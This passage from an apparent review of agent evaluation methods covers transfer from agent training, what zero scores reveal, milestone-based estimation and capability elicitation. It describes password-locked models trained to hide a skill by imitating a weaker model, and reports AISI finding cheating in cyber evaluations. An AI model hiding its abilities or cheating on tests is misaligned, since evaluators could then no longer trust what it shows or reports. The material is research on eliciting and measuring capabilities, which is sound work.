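Training in two environments instead of one did little to improve transfer. Xi and colleagues also trained the 7B model in every ordered pair of their five environments. Across the 20 pairs, the models gained an average of about 3.8 points in the three environments they had not trained in, compared with 3.4 after training in one environment. The models generally kept what they had learned in the first environment while learning the second. For example, a model trained in WebShop and then TextCraft scored 86.3 in WebShop and 82.5 in TextCraft. In the other three environments, it scored only two to four points higher than after training in WebShop alone.

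Two environments provide little variety, whereas *AgentRefine* uses thousands of invented ones. For each, GPT-4o received a short description of a person and made up a setting, a task and a list of permitted actions to suit that person. It then played both the game master and the player, as in a tabletop role-playing game. The player had to make and correct at least two mistakes in each run. The model in training saw the mistakes but was taught to produce only the correct turns, so that it would learn to recover from errors without learning to make them.

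The model trained on 4,000 of these trajectories solved 21.6% of the held-out tasks in BabyAI, SciWorld, PDDL and Jericho combined, while the model trained on 34,440 Agent-FLAN samples solved 12.0%. The advantage does not depend on GPT-4o, since training on trajectories written by an open DeepSeek model gave 19.1%. The variety of this data, or something else about it, evidently mattered more than quantity, because using eight times as many invented trajectories raised the score only from 21.6% to 23.7%.

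The corrected mistakes explain part of the result. In an experiment with 8,000 trajectories, leaving them out lowered the success rate in all four of those environments. *AgentRefine* describes the drop as affecting every task, but the ALFWorld score stayed about the same (48.5% with corrections, 49.3% without). The corrections also did not make the model more robust to new wording. Its average over the original and four reworded versions of ALFWorld was about 49% with or without them. With half as much data, the average was 31% and the score varied much more between wordings.

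Meta's chat model, which was not trained on any of these trajectories, solved 22.7% of the same held-out tasks, about as many as the best model trained on invented environments. At 70B, the chat model solved 46.1% and the model trained on invented environments solved 32.6%. Meta's general chat training therefore gave a base model at least as much transferable agent skill as this agent data did. AgentBank's results on unseen tasks were more encouraging, but its training started from Llama 2, a much weaker chat model with more room to improve.

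### Narrow habits or a hidden general skill?

The simplest explanation for narrow gains is acquisition. The model learns how one shop's search works, where cups tend to be in a simulated kitchen, and which commands each program accepts. None of this is much use elsewhere. The results for WebShop fit this explanation particularly well. Qwen3-8B's gain there survived the renaming of every action, so it was more than a memorised format, yet in the Qwen2.5 study training in WebShop raised scores elsewhere by only about five points on average for the 7B model and six for the 3B model. (The two studies used different models and training methods.)

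The activation account could still be right if training brings out a general skill but also teaches a memorised format that interferes in other environments. The agent that kept writing "click" may have known that it needed to select a product. Activation could also be narrow. If a chat model already has separate skills for shopping and searching a house, training in WebShop might activate only the first. Poor transfer is evidence against Zeng and colleagues' proposal that training activates a *general* agent ability, but not against every form of activation.

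The main experiment in *AgentRM* gives some support to the idea that language models have unused ability in unfamiliar environments. Xia and colleagues left the chat version of Llama 3 8B unchanged and trained a second model to judge its attempts in WebShop, ALFWorld and SciWorld. Using this judge to pick the best of five attempts raised the average score over nine groups of tasks from 52.7 to 61.5. In BabyAI, which was not part of the judge's training, the score rose from 52.1 to 70.6. Selection cannot improve an attempt, so the unchanged model must already have been producing some runs that were better than its usual one. But in PDDL, selection lowered the score from 37.7 to 33.3.

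A direct test would train two copies of one chat model on the same tasks, one with fixed command names and the other with names that change at random from one trajectory to the next. If a memorised format had been hiding a general skill, the second copy should do clearly better in new environments. If training had taught only habits specific to the training environment, the second copy would handle new names there but gain nothing elsewhere.

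Liu and colleagues ran a similar experiment. During reinforcement learning, they added irrelevant details to what the agent read in about half of the attempts, such as a monitor in the kitchen showing a shopping page. Of 15 scores in other environments, 11 were higher than after ordinary training, so some of the damage from narrow training seems to come from surface habits that a little variation can prevent. But 14 of the 15 scores were still lower than before training, so removing some of those habits did not reveal an underlying general skill. The result is not decisive, because they varied what the agent read but not the commands it had to write.

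## What does a score of zero on an agent task show?

In October 2023, Zeng and colleagues reported that all three sizes of Llama 2 chat scored 0.0 on the knowledge graph task. *AgentBench*, published two months earlier by Liu and colleagues, a team with several of the same members, had reported scores of 2.1, 3.6 and 8.0 for the same models on that task. These scores are also poor, but they don't support the claim that Llama 2 could not do the task at all. A score of zero applies only to the test protocol that produced it, which includes the prompt, the scaffold, the sampling settings, the number of attempts, the limits on steps and time, and the scoring rule. Changing any of these can raise the score.

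A model's speed can also affect its score. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews et al., 2026) tested agents on a simulated smartphone whose clock keeps running while the model writes. In one task, the agent has to message some colleagues, give them three minutes to reply and then order a cab. GPT-5, set to reason at length, had the best overall score (42%) but failed on time-sensitive tasks. It might have passed some of them with the same replies on faster hardware.

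### How runs ended in AgentBench

Liu and colleagues sorted the runs of their 27 models by how they ended. A *completed* run ended normally, whether or not the result was right. In an *invalid format* run, the model did not follow the required output format. In an *invalid action* run, it followed the format but chose an action the environment did not allow. A run reached the *step limit* if the model used up its turns or kept repeating itself, and the *context limit* if the history became too long for the model to read. The table gives percentages of runs.

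| Environment | Completed | Invalid format | Invalid action | Step limit | Context limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linux command line | 75.0 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 23.9 | 0.1 |
| Database | 37.9 | 53.3 | 0.0 | 8.0 | 0.7 |
| Knowledge graph | 30.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 67.9 | 2.0 |
| Card game | 51.2 | 38.5 | 10.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Lateral thinking puzzles | 14.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 82.5 | 3.5 |
| Household (ALFWorld) | 13.1 | 0.0 | 64.1 | 22.1 | 0.7 |
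| Web shopping | 54.9 | 17.2 | 0.0 | 27.8 | 0.0 |
| Web browsing | 56.6 | 0.0 | 8.4 | 35.0 | 0.0 |

The 19 open models completed 39.1% of their runs, compared with 61.5% for the commercial models. Format errors ended 10.4% of the open models' runs, invalid actions ended 13.6%, and the step limit ended 36.9%. Liu and colleagues attribute the format errors and invalid actions mostly to poor instruction following, and say that reaching the step limit often indicates weak ability over many turns. If they are right, poor instruction following explains about two fifths of the open models' incomplete runs.

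The categories record how a run ended but not why, and the protocol may have caused some of the failures at the step limit. Once a history passed roughly 3,500 tokens, the scaffold removed the oldest messages and told the model only how many were missing. An agent that can't see which cabinets it has opened may well open them again. (GPT-4 worked under the same rule and still solved 78% of the household tasks.)

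Completed runs could also fail. In the Linux environment, 75% of runs ended normally but the average success rate was 10.8%, so about six out of seven completed runs had the wrong result, and fixing the interface would not have helped them. In the household environment, 13.1% of runs ended normally and 13.0% succeeded, so nearly all the failures were runs that did not end normally.

### Zero successes in 460 tasks

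The 7B version of Llama 2 chat solved none of the 460 MiniWoB++ browser tasks in the AgentTuning experiment. Suppose these tasks are a random sample of a larger population, and the model would solve a share q of that population. The chance of seeing no success is then (1 − q)^460. Setting this equal to 5% gives

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/460) ≈ 0.65%.

So we can be 95% confident that the model's average success rate on such tasks is below 0.65%. Smaller tests give much weaker limits. The household test in AgentBench had 50 tasks, and nine of the 19 open models scored zero on it. The same calculation puts their upper limit at 5.8%, so a model that solves one such task in twenty could still have scored zero.

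The limit applies only to the prompt and decoding method used in the test. Zeng and colleagues mostly used greedy decoding (temperature zero), as AgentBench did. Suppose a model's first move on every task is the wrong button with probability 60% and the right one with probability 40%, and it makes no other mistakes. Its success rate would be 40% with sampling but zero with greedy decoding, which always picks the more likely button. A single greedy run on each task therefore can't show how often the model would succeed with sampling, however many tasks there are.

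### Small errors in long tasks

Invalid actions limit how often even a model that plans well can finish a long task, because small error rates compound over many turns, as in the earlier 35-turn example. GPT-4's successful ALFWorld runs in the AgentTuning data averaged about 13.5 turns. Suppose that a run of that length succeeds only if every action is valid, and that errors are independent. If each action is valid with probability v, the model's success rate cannot exceed v^13.5.

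| Valid actions per turn | Highest possible success rate |
|---|---|
| 80% | 5% |
| 90% | 24% |
| 95% | 50% |
| 99% | 87% |

A model with perfect plans but only 80% valid actions would fail at least 19 times out of 20. Training that only taught it to write commands properly could raise its score from 5% to 87%. This illustration does not fit any model's results. Real tasks vary in length, and the short ones would raise the average somewhat. A model can also sometimes recover from an invalid action. In their ALFWorld prompt, Zeng and colleagues told the model that "Nothing happened" meant an invalid action and that it should try something else.

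*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses the same reasoning to calculate the length of task a model can handle. If a model has a constant success rate of v per step, it completes half of the tasks that are ln(0.5)/ln(v) steps long. That is about 7 steps at 90%, 69 at 99% and 138 at 99.5%. On a benchmark with only long tasks, one model may therefore score near zero while a slightly more accurate one does well. But the paper also finds that models' success rates vary from step to step, and that models may correct their mistakes.

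How much one mistake matters depends on the task and the model. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) analysed 10,664 runs and found that success fell roughly geometrically as tasks got longer, as the simple calculation predicts. The fall was steepest in a cipher task, where one early wrong edit spoils everything after it. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR's researchers read failed runs by GPT-4 and a later model, and found the later model much better at adapting to its mistakes instead of repeating them.

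Toby Ord, a philosopher, proposed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute that a task would take a person. If so, the longest tasks it completes 80% of the time should be about a third as long as the longest it completes half the time. METR found that they were only a sixth to a quarter as long. According to *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), Ord concluded that year that the failure rate probably declines as a task goes on.

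*Within-task hazards of AI agents* objects that differences between tasks can produce the same pattern. If there are 100 runs on hard tasks, where half of the remaining runs fail each hour, and 100 on easy tasks, where a tenth fail each hour, then 30% of all runs fail in the first hour, 24% of the remainder in the second and 19% in the third. Yet the failure rate within each kind of task never changes. A zero on long tasks is ambiguous in the same way, because the model may make many small mistakes or the tasks may contain one step that it cannot do. Success rates at different task lengths don't show which explanation is right, but repeated runs of the same task can help.

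### All-or-nothing scoring

In *Multi-step SWE* (2026), an agent keeps building on its own code, and an attempt counts as solved only if it gets full credit at every step. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, passed 56.8% of its steps but solved only 18.5% of its attempts. On 38 of the 69 tasks, every model failed all four of its attempts, but a model can score zero on one of these tasks after passing most of its steps.

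*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) gives partial credit, so it is possible to see how much a strict rule would hide. It reports results for 699 pairs of a model and a software task, with five runs per pair. Only 14 pairs earned nothing in all five runs, and only 26 earned full credit in all five. A rule that required full credit every time would therefore give a zero to 673 pairs, or 96%, although only 2% never earned any credit. (Few benchmarks are this strict.)

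Even when a task gives partial credit, a model can score zero because it didn't complete a required final step. WebShop scores a purchase by the share of requested features it has, including the price, multiplied by a factor for the type of product. If a shopper wants two attributes, one option and a price below some limit, an item of the right type that meets two of these four conditions scores 0.5. But a model that finds the perfect item and runs out of turns before clicking "buy now" scores zero.

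Researchers have had a similar debate about abilities that seem to appear suddenly as models grow, which *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) described. In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that the choice of metric may create these jumps. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises their case, exact-match accuracy can jump while the probability of each correct token improves smoothly. For instance, if a model must get all ten tokens of an answer right and its accuracy per token rises from 50% to 70% to 90%, its score rises from about 0.1% to 3% to 35%.

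*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) notes that Schaeffer and colleagues do not reject all-or-nothing metrics. Their point is that an ability may develop more predictably than such a metric suggests. But smoother metrics do not remove every jump:

- The 2022 paper had already tested three text-generation tasks with metrics that give partial credit, and the jumps remained.
- *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) scored models on two multiple-choice tests by the probability they gave the correct answer. Performance still improved only after the pre-training loss had fallen below a certain level.
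- *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) used a continuous error measure on addition problems. Results from different training runs still fell into two separate groups.

*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) also questions how Schaeffer and colleagues decided which results to call emergent. If four models of increasing size scored 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, their criterion would not count this as emergence, despite the 70-point jump between the last two models.

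None of these replies tested agents, but they are a reason not to assume that a model scoring zero is making steady progress. Even if a finer measure improves smoothly while the score stays at zero, that does not show that the model can do the task. At 50% accuracy per token, the model in the example gives the full answer about once in a thousand attempts.

### When a larger model scores lower

Larger models from the same family usually do better, and Llama 2 chat followed this pattern on general tests. In Zeng and colleagues' tests on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the three sizes scored 27.7, 37.5 and 54.7, from smallest to largest. The models' scores on web tasks, before any agent training, were very different.

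| Task | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniWoB++ | 0.0 | 19.6 | 0.7 |
| WebShop | 4.4 | 7.2 | 1.5 |
| Mind2Web | 3.7 | 2.3 | 0.2 |
| WebArena | 1.23 | 1.11 | 0.62 |

Of the 12 agent tasks in the experiment, these were the only four on which the 70B model did worse than the 13B model. The WebArena difference is only about four tasks out of 812, but on MiniWoB++ the 13B model solved about 90 of 460 tasks and the 70B model about three. That gap is too large to be due to chance. The 70B model is also unlikely to have had less knowledge of how to click buttons, because it did better than the 13B model, which is from the same family, on mathematics, coding and general knowledge. It probably failed for a reason other than lack of competence, such as writing its actions in the wrong format. The MiniWoB++ prompt required actions to match a regular expression, a strict pattern for valid text.

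The test protocol also affected WebShop scores. In AgentBench, the three models scored 11.6, 25.3 and 5.6, about two and a half to four times their scores in AgentTuning. AgentBench's prompt listed the available buttons on every turn, while AgentTuning's published prompt had no separate list. The list may have helped, but the two tests could also have differed in other ways. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 scored about the same in both, so the protocol seems to have mattered much more for the weaker models.

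The 70B model was still the worst of the three in AgentBench, so the problem was not specific to one prompt. Liu and colleagues were surprised that the 13B and 70B models had such similar overall scores, but they got the same result when they reran the experiments. They suggested that the 70B model needed more pre-training, because both models had trained on 2 trillion tokens and a larger model should have more. Too little pre-training might explain a small advantage in general, but not why the 70B model was clearly ahead on general tests and far behind on shopping.

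The 13B model's higher score doesn't prove that the 70B model had the skill. Since the 13B model scored 19.6 on MiniWoB++, the 70B model could plausibly have solved about a fifth of the tasks under a better protocol. The 13B score is much weaker evidence that the 70B model could have reached 60.7, the score it got after agent training, before that training.

### Zeros that stay at zero

*Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) describes a case where neither repeated attempts nor changes to the agent made much difference. A small coding model called E4B attempted 128 tasks eight times each and never solved 83 of them. Bad luck could explain some of these failures, since a model with a 10% chance of solving a task on each attempt would fail all eight attempts 43% of the time.

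Two modified versions of the agent then made eight more runs between them on each of the 83 tasks. If the success rate on every task had been 10%, these 664 runs would have produced about 66 successes. They produced 10, spread over seven tasks, and the other 76 tasks stayed unsolved in all 16 runs. Changes to the agent did help on other tasks. The most successful version solved 24 tasks more often than before and 11 less often. The original agent had already solved at least 17 of those 24 at least once.

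The model may still be able to solve some of the 76 tasks, because 16 attempts can miss a rare success. But the average success rate in the new runs was 1.5%, so it is very unlikely that the model can solve most of them. The natural explanation is that it lacks something these tasks require.

Even with a better format, a model can still score zero on many tasks. With the ASAP scaffold of Qin and colleagues, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base solved 18.7% of Terminal-Bench tasks within four attempts and 20.2% within eight, so the last four attempts added only one or two of the 89 tasks. Under the same protocol, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base solved 40 tasks within eight attempts, compared with 18 for the older model, so another frozen base model could solve at least 22 of the tasks that the older one failed. Some other format might suit the older model better, but neither the improved format nor the extra attempts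 closed the gap.

Partial scores can also show that an agent with a success rate of zero made little progress. *EmbodiedLab* (2026) tests whether agents can find things out by carrying out experiments. In its optimisation tasks, the agent decides what to try, how often to try it and when to stop. Four of the seven agents never succeeded on these tasks, and their average attainment, a graded measure of how far they got, was at most 0.08. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded 30% of the time, with an average attainment of 0.55.

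When every model fails a task, the cause may be the task or the scoring. On the hardest task in *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, all seven models scored between 2.3% and 2.7%. Such close scores suggest a shared obstacle, which could be a very difficult requirement or a fault in the test. In *FrontierCS 2* (2026), none of the 12 agents passed any of 16 research tasks, but each agent had only one run per task, and each model ran in only one scaffold. These zeros show that the tasks are hard for current agents, but not what any particular model lacks.

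### Measuring improvement from zero

A baseline near zero can make the gain from training look much larger than it is. On MiniWoB++, the 70B model went from solving about 3 tasks to about 279, a 93-fold improvement. If the untuned model had solved one more task, the improvement would have been 70-fold, although the gain in percentage points would hardly have changed. The 7B model started at exactly zero, so its relative gain is undefined.

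Zeng and colleagues reported that the 70B model's overall held-out score rose by 176%. If the untuned 70B model had matched the 13B model's score of 19.6 on MiniWoB++, the increase would have been about 130%. The untuned 70B model's suspiciously low score on that benchmark therefore accounts for about a quarter of the reported percentage.

The choice of baseline matters even more for estimating what the agent trajectories added. AgentLM's gains are much smaller when measured against the models trained on chat data alone.

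| Size | Gain over the untuned model | Gain over chat data only |
|---|---|---|
| 7B | 76% | 5% |
| 13B | 57% | −4% |
| 70B | 176% | 43% |

Another possible mistake is to credit training with a gain that a better prompt could have produced. In the ASAP experiments, changing the notation from JSON to Markdown with XML raised a frozen base model's score from 4.3% to 33.0%. If a developer had instead trained that model in JSON until it reached 33%, comparing the two models only in JSON would have made the whole gain look like the effect of training. A fair comparison requires finding a good prompt and scaffold for both models, since these may help the trained model as well.

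## How can an unused skill be told from a missing one?

It makes sense to start with tests that don't change the model's weights, because trying a better prompt takes much less work than training a model or building new test environments. Suppose a chat model is given 100 tasks in which it has to find out why a program on a Linux server has stopped working and get it running again. The model scores 0 out of 100 when it gets one attempt per task at temperature zero, has to write its commands in JSON and sees no worked examples.

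### Tests with frozen weights

Reading the failed runs takes only time. Suppose 62 ended in malformed JSON, 8 stopped after the model told the user what to type, 20 reached the step limit, and 10 ended with a wrong repair. Guidelines from METR (2024) would class the malformed commands and early stops as *spurious failures*, which a small fix can remove on nearly every kind of task. *Real failures*, such as reasoning wrongly about a difficult technical concept, have no obvious fix. METR also describes *tradeoffs*, where a fix for one task may hurt performance on another. For example, an agent may check each step so carefully that it runs out of tokens.

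Reading a transcript can't show whether a run would have succeeded without its spurious failure. METR allows evaluators to fix the problem and rerun the task, patch it and let the run continue, or count the run as a success. The first two options test whether the interface caused the failure, while the third assumes it did. In this example, the third option would give the model a score of 70%. METR warns that evaluators can overestimate a model if they wrongly treat failures as spurious.

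The test may also be at fault, for instance if the scoring program has a bug. METR suggests running a reference model through the same procedure. If a model known to be good at such repairs also scores zero, the evaluators should check the test before they look for missing skills in the model being tested.

The evaluators then change the format so that the model writes each command as plain text between two tags. Malformed commands now end only 3 runs, but the model solves just 9 tasks. Most of the runs that had ended in bad JSON would apparently have failed anyway. If the model had solved 60 tasks, the interface would have explained most of its earlier failure to solve any. A small gain is less conclusive, because some other format might suit the model better.

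A worked example can fix problems that a new format doesn't, such as stopping too early. With an example from an unrelated task, such as renaming files, the model solves 14 tasks. Errors of format, stopping or refusal end only 2 of the 86 failed runs, so problems with the interface don't explain the other 84. With an example of a similar repair, the model solves 26 tasks, but the extra 12 are weak evidence that it already had the skill, because the example may have given away part of the solution. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* that a reasonable prompt doesn't effectively provide the skill being tested. For example, a prompt testing whether a model can translate French words may ask it to imitate a professional translator, but may not include a French-English dictionary. A short prefix, such as the first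 few characters of a command, gives away very little.

So far the model has had one attempt per task in each test. The evaluators now raise the temperature and allow 64 attempts per task, and the model solves 45 tasks at least once, including the 14. If those successes are genuine, they rule out acquisition for the 45 tasks. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so evaluators need to read successful runs as well as failed ones.

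The model solves 5 of the 55 unsolved tasks when given another 64 attempts at each, with ten times as many tokens per attempt. Larger budgets are worth trying because AISI, working with the security company Irregular, found that recent models could make good use of 10 to 50 times more tokens than cyber evaluations usually allow, and solved some tasks for the first time. But the evaluators can't credit all five successes to the larger budget, because they chose tasks the model had failed, and some of those failures were probably bad luck. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* similarly treats the few new successes of its modified agents as what more runs of the original agent would have produced. The reason for the five successes doesn't affect whether the model has the skill, because the same weights solved the tasks.

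Evaluators can also extrapolate from a few samples. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) uses between one and 100 samples per problem to predict success within up to 1,000 attempts, and checks the predictions against 10,000 samples per problem. There is little to extrapolate from when every attempt at a single task fails. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) notes that the standard pass@k estimate is then zero for every k, even though the true success rate may be above zero.

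For the 50 tasks still unsolved, the evaluators divide the repair into four milestones: finding the relevant error message, working out the cause, writing the repair and restarting the program. At each milestone they supply the earlier steps and let the model continue 64 times. On 20 of the tasks, the model passes every milestone at least once, with average success rates of 10%, 10%, 50% and 60%. Multiplying these gives a success rate of about 0.3% for the whole task. A model with that rate would have about a two-in-three chance of failing 128 attempts in a row, so poor reliability is enough to explain why these 20 tasks went unsolved.

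On the other 30 tasks, the model never works out the cause, even when given the right error message. When told the cause, it writes a good repair about half the time. The full attempts had seldom tested this diagnosis because the model rarely found the message. The evaluators still can't exclude a 1% success rate at working out the cause, but the whole task would then succeed only about once in 3,300 attempts. If they set a limit of fewer attempts than that, they can rule out poor reliability as the explanation for these 30 tasks. A missing skill is then the main remaining explanation, compared with poor reliability for 56 tasks and interface errors for 14.

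### Estimating success that is too rare to observe

*Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) tested two methods for evaluating agents on tasks they complete too rarely for evaluators to measure success directly. One uses milestones to predict success on the whole task, and the other is based on expert help. Phuong and colleagues had proposed both methods earlier that year.

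The milestone estimate is

P(task) = P(M₁) × P(M₂ | M₁) × … × P(Mₙ | Mₙ₋₁),

where each factor is the chance of passing a milestone after passing the one before it. Højmark and colleagues ran GPT-4o, and GPT-3.5-turbo for the easier tasks, on ten tasks that an agent had to solve in several dependent steps. They compared 100 complete runs of each task with an estimate from 100 attempts at each milestone. When a complete run counted only if the agent passed every milestone in order, the estimates were good, and only one task's true success rate fell outside its 97.5% interval. When a correct final answer was enough, the true rate fell outside the interval for seven of the ten tasks, and the method consistently underestimated it.

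The agents found routes that skipped milestones or reached them in a different order. Højmark and colleagues chose tasks with a natural sequence, and they expect the bias to be worse in work such as debugging a large program, which has many reasonable starting points. In the invented case, the model might get a program running by reinstalling it, without working out why it had stopped. A zero at one milestone shows only that the model failed by that route, so the evaluators also need the full attempts.

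In the expert method, the model proposes several actions at each step. A program ranks them by how likely the model was to write them, and a human expert takes the first one that seems to make progress. If the expert chooses the action in position i, the method multiplies the estimated success rate by 1 / (i(i + 1)). This factor is at most one half, even if nearly everything the model proposes would work. An agent whose first proposal is accepted at each of five steps would get an estimate of 1/32, or about 3%. In tests on the same set of tasks, the estimates were consistently too low and showed little relation to the true rates. Expert help can still show that a model sometimes proposes the right action, but it doesn't give a reliable estimate of the success rate.

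Both methods came out of work on dangerous capabilities, where evaluators may want to use a record of failures as a guarantee. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) calculated how much such a record can guarantee, using a case in which two early Gemini models each failed all ten runs at each of a task's four milestones. If any failure sends the agent back to the beginning, each model's forty failures support the claim, at 97.5% confidence, that it has at most a 1% chance of finishing within 185 attempts, counting each try at a milestone as one attempt. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the same failures support that claim for only 10 attempts, because the agent needs just one success at each milestone instead of four in a row.

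Coding agents often keep their files after a mistake, so they may be closer to the 10-attempt case. Both figures also assume that the agent must take this route and that it does no better in real use than from the prepared starting points. The milestone tests cannot check either assumption.

Statisticians have other ways to estimate rare events. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) changed a model's weights to make a rare output more common, sampled from the changed model, and weighted each sample by how much less likely the original model was to produce it. With GPT-2, 128 samples gave usable estimates for events rarer than one in ten million, although the error at the 95th percentile averaged a factor of about 16. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) instead multiplies the conditional probabilities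 of reaching each higher level of a score from the level below. This resembles the milestone method, except that a program chooses the levels.

Yang and colleagues' idea could in principle directly test the activation account. Researchers would train a model until it succeeds, then calculate how likely the starting model was to produce the same successful runs. Yue and colleagues made a similar check on two mathematics problems. But Yang and colleagues tested only small models, with about 120 million and 2.6 billion weights, and did not use agent tasks. Their method also needs a smooth measure of how close an output is to the rare event, which would be hard to define for a task like repairing a server.

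### Light training and its controls

For the 30 tasks where a skill seems to be missing, the evaluators can fine-tune three copies of the model on just 100 examples each. The first copy trains on general conversations. The second trains on trajectories from other command-line tasks, none of which involve finding out why a program stopped. The third trains on trajectories in which an agent does find out why a program stopped, but on other servers. As a control, the evaluators repeat everything with a weaker model that also scored zero on these tasks. The table shows how many of the 30 tasks each copy solves at least once in 64 attempts.

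| Training | Tested model | Weaker model |
|---|---|---|
| None, 64 new attempts | 1 | 0 |
| General conversations | 3 | 0 |
| Other command-line tasks | 4 | 1 |
| Working out causes | 21 | 19 |

Trajectories from other tasks help barely more than conversations do, so they haven't brought out much agent skill. Without the conversation control, the evaluators might have credited all four successes to agent training. AgentTuning's results for the smaller models needed the same control. If the other command-line tasks had raised the score to 20, that would have been good evidence of an unused skill, because those examples never showed how to find a cause.

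The weaker model gains almost as much as the stronger one, so both seem to have learned most of what they needed from the examples. If the evaluators had tested only the stronger model, its jump to 21 tasks would have looked like activation. If the weaker model had reached only 2 tasks, the stronger one would have to have something the weaker one lacked, which could be a hidden skill or just a better ability to learn from examples. The control depends on the weaker model really lacking the skill, so the best choice is a model whose developer has disclosed what its training data contained.

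Testing transfer comes last because it may require a new environment. Suppose the copy trained on working out causes still solves 19 of its 21 tasks after the evaluators rename the commands, and also solves some repairs on network equipment that it had failed before. That would show that it learned more than a fixed sequence of commands, but not whether it had the skill before training. If it solved only 3 tasks after the renaming, the training would mostly have taught it a routine tied to the old names.

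### Skills that researchers hid on purpose

Light training is a useful test only if it usually finds a skill that is present. Greenblatt and colleagues checked this with models whose hidden skills they knew. They trained each model to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. For programming, for example, a DeepSeek model with 7 billion weights imitated the poor answers of Pythia-1B unless the prompt contained the password. The researchers then tried to recover the good answers without the password.

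On tasks with long answers, a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. MMLU's multiple-choice questions required a few hundred, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries little information. Training on one subject usually unlocked other locked subjects too, even when each had its own password.

Training worked less well with poor demonstrations. When the demonstrations came from Llama 7B, which often made mistakes, the locked models did better than Llama 7B but often stayed far below their hidden level, however many examples they saw. Training on a subject outside the locked set wasn't very effective either. So in the invented case, a model that gains little from training on other command-line tasks could still have a hidden ability to work out causes.

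Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, using only a signal for whether each answer was right. In one method, the model made 640 attempts in each of 50 rounds and trained on the best 64. Such methods recovered most of the hidden skill in programming and in explaining mistakes in code. They did worse in mathematics, where the model was imitating Pythia-1B's very poor answers and seldom found a good solution to learn from. When the locked model produced random tokens, reinforcement learning couldn't recover the skill. It is similarly unlikely to help a model with a true zero baseline, so its failure is weak evidence that the model lacks the skill.

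The researchers did not properly test prompting, because they made no special effort to make their models resist it. On MMLU, however, they trained the locked model to do badly even when the prompt included a correctly answered example. So a model can have a skill and still fail to show it after seeing a good example.

Two details support the use of controls. Training locked models on the weak model's answers slightly raised their scores on two of the four main tasks, so a small gain after training may not come from anything good in the data. The researchers had produced the weak answers by training smaller models on the strong models' answers. The smaller models still couldn't imitate those answers well, which suggests that good demonstrations weren't enough to teach the skill to a model that lacked it.

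Natural skills may be harder to recover than these, because Greenblatt and colleagues trained the strong behaviour deliberately. In a toy experiment with very small models, those locked from the start of training needed two to four times as many examples to recover the skill as those locked afterwards. None of the tasks was an agent task, so it is unknown how many demonstrations would recover a hidden ability to work through a long repair.

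### What evaluators do in practice

METR's guidelines aim to measure what a model could do after a moderate amount of further work, because others may fine-tune it or build better tools for it. Evaluators should therefore give it at least basic training in following instructions, using tools and acting as an agent. They use a separate set of development tasks to find the causes of failure, and try to fix at least the five most important. On the final test, they correct spurious failures but not real ones. They then state that they know of no easy way to improve the score dramatically, and ideally another team tries to prove them wrong. METR also suggests trying the procedure on a password-locked model.

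By design, the procedure doesn't distinguish an unused skill from one that is easy to teach. In the invented case, evaluators who trained the model to work out causes could credit it with 21 tasks that it probably couldn't do before. This is sensible for judging risk, since anyone with access to the weights could do the same training, but the result would be misleading as evidence of what the model learned in pre-training. METR called its advice informed guesses because it had not yet run a full evaluation this way or confirmed that its types of failure behave as expected.

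Under AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, researchers set a suitable baseline, run a pilot study, fix glaring failures and try all the prompting techniques that could help. They also report failed attempts so that colleagues don't repeat them. According to AISI, research suggests that elicitation can improve performance as much as training with 5 to 20 times more computing power.

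Evaluators have recently paid more attention to the budget. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the limits on computing power changes both the measured capability and the difficulty of the tasks that agents can solve. In a July note on metrics, METR (2026) explains that a score at one fixed budget is enough only if the score soon stops rising as the budget grows. Otherwise, evaluators should report how the score changes with the budget. The Decoder reports that, in AISI's tests, newer models scored below their predecessors on about 10% to 30% of tasks. If a newer model scores zero on a task that an earlier model solved, evaluators therefore have good reason to re-examine that score.

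Developers can rule out some interface errors by giving evaluators suitable access. For its June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received the final model, a "railfree" version, the model's raw reasoning and a guide to setting up OpenAI's scaffold. The railfree version presumably had fewer safety restrictions, which would help evaluators tell a refusal from an inability. OpenAI had to approve METR's report before publication.

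When a scaffold doesn't suit a model, it is sometimes best not to score the model. When METR (2026) updated its estimates in January, it covered only 14 of the 33 models it had assessed before. Of the rest, some were no longer available, and others, including GPT-2 and GPT-3, would have needed significant changes to the scaffold.

### What to report with a zero

*PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, proposes a protocol for preregistering and reporting evaluations. Preregistration would help here by fixing how many prompts evaluators try on the starting model and on the trained one. For the invented baseline, a useful report would contain at least the following.

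| Detail | Invented baseline |
|---|---|
| Prompt | Task description, no worked examples |
| Format | Commands in JSON, with no second chance after an error |
| Decoding | Temperature zero |
| Attempts and limits | One attempt at each of 100 tasks, with the step and token limits |
| Error types | 62 malformed commands, 8 early stops, 20 at the step limit, 10 wrong repairs |
| Prior agent training | Chat model; its developer reports agent trajectories in mid-training but not how many |

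The report should also give the results for any other formats and budgets the evaluators tried, including those that didn't help. Prior agent training is often the hardest detail to supply because only the developer knows what the model was trained on. If the developer hasn't disclosed it, the report should list it as unknown.
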